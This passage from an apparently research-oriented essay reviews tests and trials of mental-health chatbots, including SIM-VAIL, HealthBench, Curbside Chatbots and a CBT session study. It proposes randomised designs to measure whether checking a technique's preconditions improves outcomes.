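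The psychologists' comments are more informative. One criticised a chatbot for offering four options to a severely depressed patient with little energy, which may have been more than the patient could handle. Another comment was that the chatbots kept patients comfortable and avoided deeper emotional work, which amounts to withholding a technique.

SIM-VAIL, the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, comes closest to a paired design. Simulated users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability, and psychologically healthy ones, approached chatbots with the same six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. Chatbots behaved less harmfully with the healthy users, and the risk of a given request depended strongly on who made it. But the main score measures harmful behaviour, so a chatbot could score well while treating healthy people as fragile. The simulated users were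 also trying to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test for general medical questions, has a section on context-seeking. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) says this section measures whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them, which is what a chatbot should do when a precondition is unknown. However, Pombal and colleagues note that HealthBench scores only the final reply, so it can't show whether the model uses the user's answer.

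| Test | Whole conversations | Counts unsuitable help | Counts missing help | Changes one fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounselBench | No | Yes | Only vague or cold answers | No |
| VERA-MH | Yes | False alarms about suicide | Missed suicide risk | No |
| MindEval | Yes | Within broad marks | Within broad marks | No |
| SIM-VAIL | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, by giving different users the same intention |
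| HealthBench, context-seeking | Final reply only | No | Missing questions | No |

### Cases where no treatment may be right

A test also needs cases in which the person requires no technique. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) includes two among its 19 written cases. One person is grieving normally three weeks after losing a spouse, and the other is under everyday stress. The researchers wrote three versions of each case, from the perspectives of a clinician, a relative and the person, and paired each version with each of five questions. They put every combination to 41 models three times and collected 35,055 replies.

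When asked simply what they would recommend, models held back in the stress and bereavement cases, naming an average of 1.6 interventions for stress and 5.0 for bereavement, compared with 11.8 across all the cases. When they rated a list of options for each case, they put doing nothing first or joint first for stress 93% of the time. For bereavement, they rated supportive therapy higher than no therapy (2.8 versus 1.8 on a scale from −3 to 3).

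Flathers and colleagues did not set an answer key because experts disagree about many of the treatments, so these figures can't show that a count of 5.0 is too high. The count also includes helplines and books. A widow may well want the phone number of a bereavement group, and grief counselling now looks unlikely to harm people who are grieving normally.

In replies about stress, models recommended the meditation app Headspace 6.5% of the time when the question was open, but 84% of the time when they were asked whether they would recommend any apps, even though they could have answered no. A user who asks a chatbot for a breathing exercise puts similar pressure on it, so a paired test should include users who request the technique by name as well as users who only describe a problem.

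Models often stated a precondition without being asked. Of 246 replies that mentioned complicated grief therapy for the recently bereaved person, 211 said it wasn't needed yet or would be needed only if the grief persisted. This is encouraging, but these replies left the user to check whether the condition was met, and a chatbot that guides someone through a technique has to check that itself.

The study also shows why a pair should differ in only one fact. Models gave clinicians fuller and more technical advice than they gave patients. But in the 17 cases about a disorder, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, while the patient's version named it in only seven. The difference in advice could come from who was asking or from the missing diagnosis, and the design can't separate them.

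### Sessions with real people

Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues tested a CBT chatbot on 65 university students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Each student had one 30-minute session, during which a second model tracked the time and the conversation and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum score of 66.

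The chatbot reached 40 points, the usual threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies. In the six best of those studies, the humans did not score reliably higher than the chatbot.

The chatbot did better than the humans at empathy and collaboration. It was weaker at identifying key beliefs, guiding students to their own conclusions and adapting its techniques to the person. We would expect a chatbot that doesn't check preconditions to adapt poorly, but the total score can't show whether this one skipped the check. A session could score below 40 either because the chatbot questioned a true thought or because it questioned a doubtful one clumsily.

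Herbener and colleagues avoided the problems of simulated users, but they had no matched pairs because no student came twice with one fact changed. The raters also knew they were reading a chatbot's work. Herbener and colleagues add that skill in a transcript is different from clinical effectiveness, which only a trial with patients can measure.

### A trial of technique choices

The best-known trial of this kind tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, with 210 people. BN and colleagues report that it significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, as well as the risk of eating disorders. Such a trial tests the chatbot as a whole. Users received warmth, attention, practice and many techniques, and any of these could have helped.

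Comparing users who received a technique with users who didn't wouldn't solve this, because the chatbot chooses techniques according to how users are doing. Suppose it examines the evidence with 80 of 100 mildly distressed users and 20 of 100 severely distressed users, and that 70% of the mild group and 30% of the severe group would improve whatever it did. Among the 100 users who received the technique, 56 + 6 = 62 improve. Among the 100 who didn't, 14 + 24 = 38 improve. The technique would appear to raise the improvement rate by 24 percentage points even though it had no effect.

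A trial can avoid this by choosing the technique at random during the conversation. When a user voices a fear and the chatbot can't tell whether it is already confirmed, the chatbot would be randomly assigned either to examine the evidence or to listen and help with the next practical step without questioning the thought. The trial should randomise only these unclear cases, because it would be unethical to ask a woman for evidence against a diagnosis she has just reported. It should never randomise users who are in danger, suicidal or recently traumatised.

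The next day, a questionnaire would ask how distressed the user is and whether the feared event had already happened, or someone had confirmed it, when they wrote. Asking a day later is better than asking straight away, since people called debriefing helpful even when it wasn't. The researchers can then calculate

effect of the precondition = benefit of the technique when it holds − benefit when it fails

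where the benefit is how much further distress falls with the technique than with the other reply. Suppose that distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, falls by 2.0 with the technique and 1.2 without it when the thought is open to doubt. When the thought is true, it falls by 0.6 with the technique and 1.3 without. The benefits are 0.8 and −0.7, so the precondition makes a difference of 1.5 points. If the benefit were 0.8 in both cases, the precondition wouldn't matter and the designer could drop the check.

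If changes in distress have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, such a trial needs about 200 users in each of its four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. If only 30% of the unclear fears turn out to be true, researchers would have to recruit more than 1,300 people to find 400 whose fears are true. Each user should count only once, at the first suitable conversation, because a bad experience could affect how they respond to later ones.

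A separate trial could test whether the checks help over time. Researchers would randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without the checks, keeping the safety rules identical. They should follow users for at least three months, because a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials, cited by BN and colleagues, found that the benefits had largely disappeared by then. Clinicians who don't know which version a user had would read a sample of the conversations and count misapplied and wrongly withheld techniques. If the checks reduce these errors but users get no better, the designers have probably chosen preconditions that matter little. If the errors are as common with the checks as without them, the model isn't making the checks properly, and the trial hasn't yet tested whether they help.
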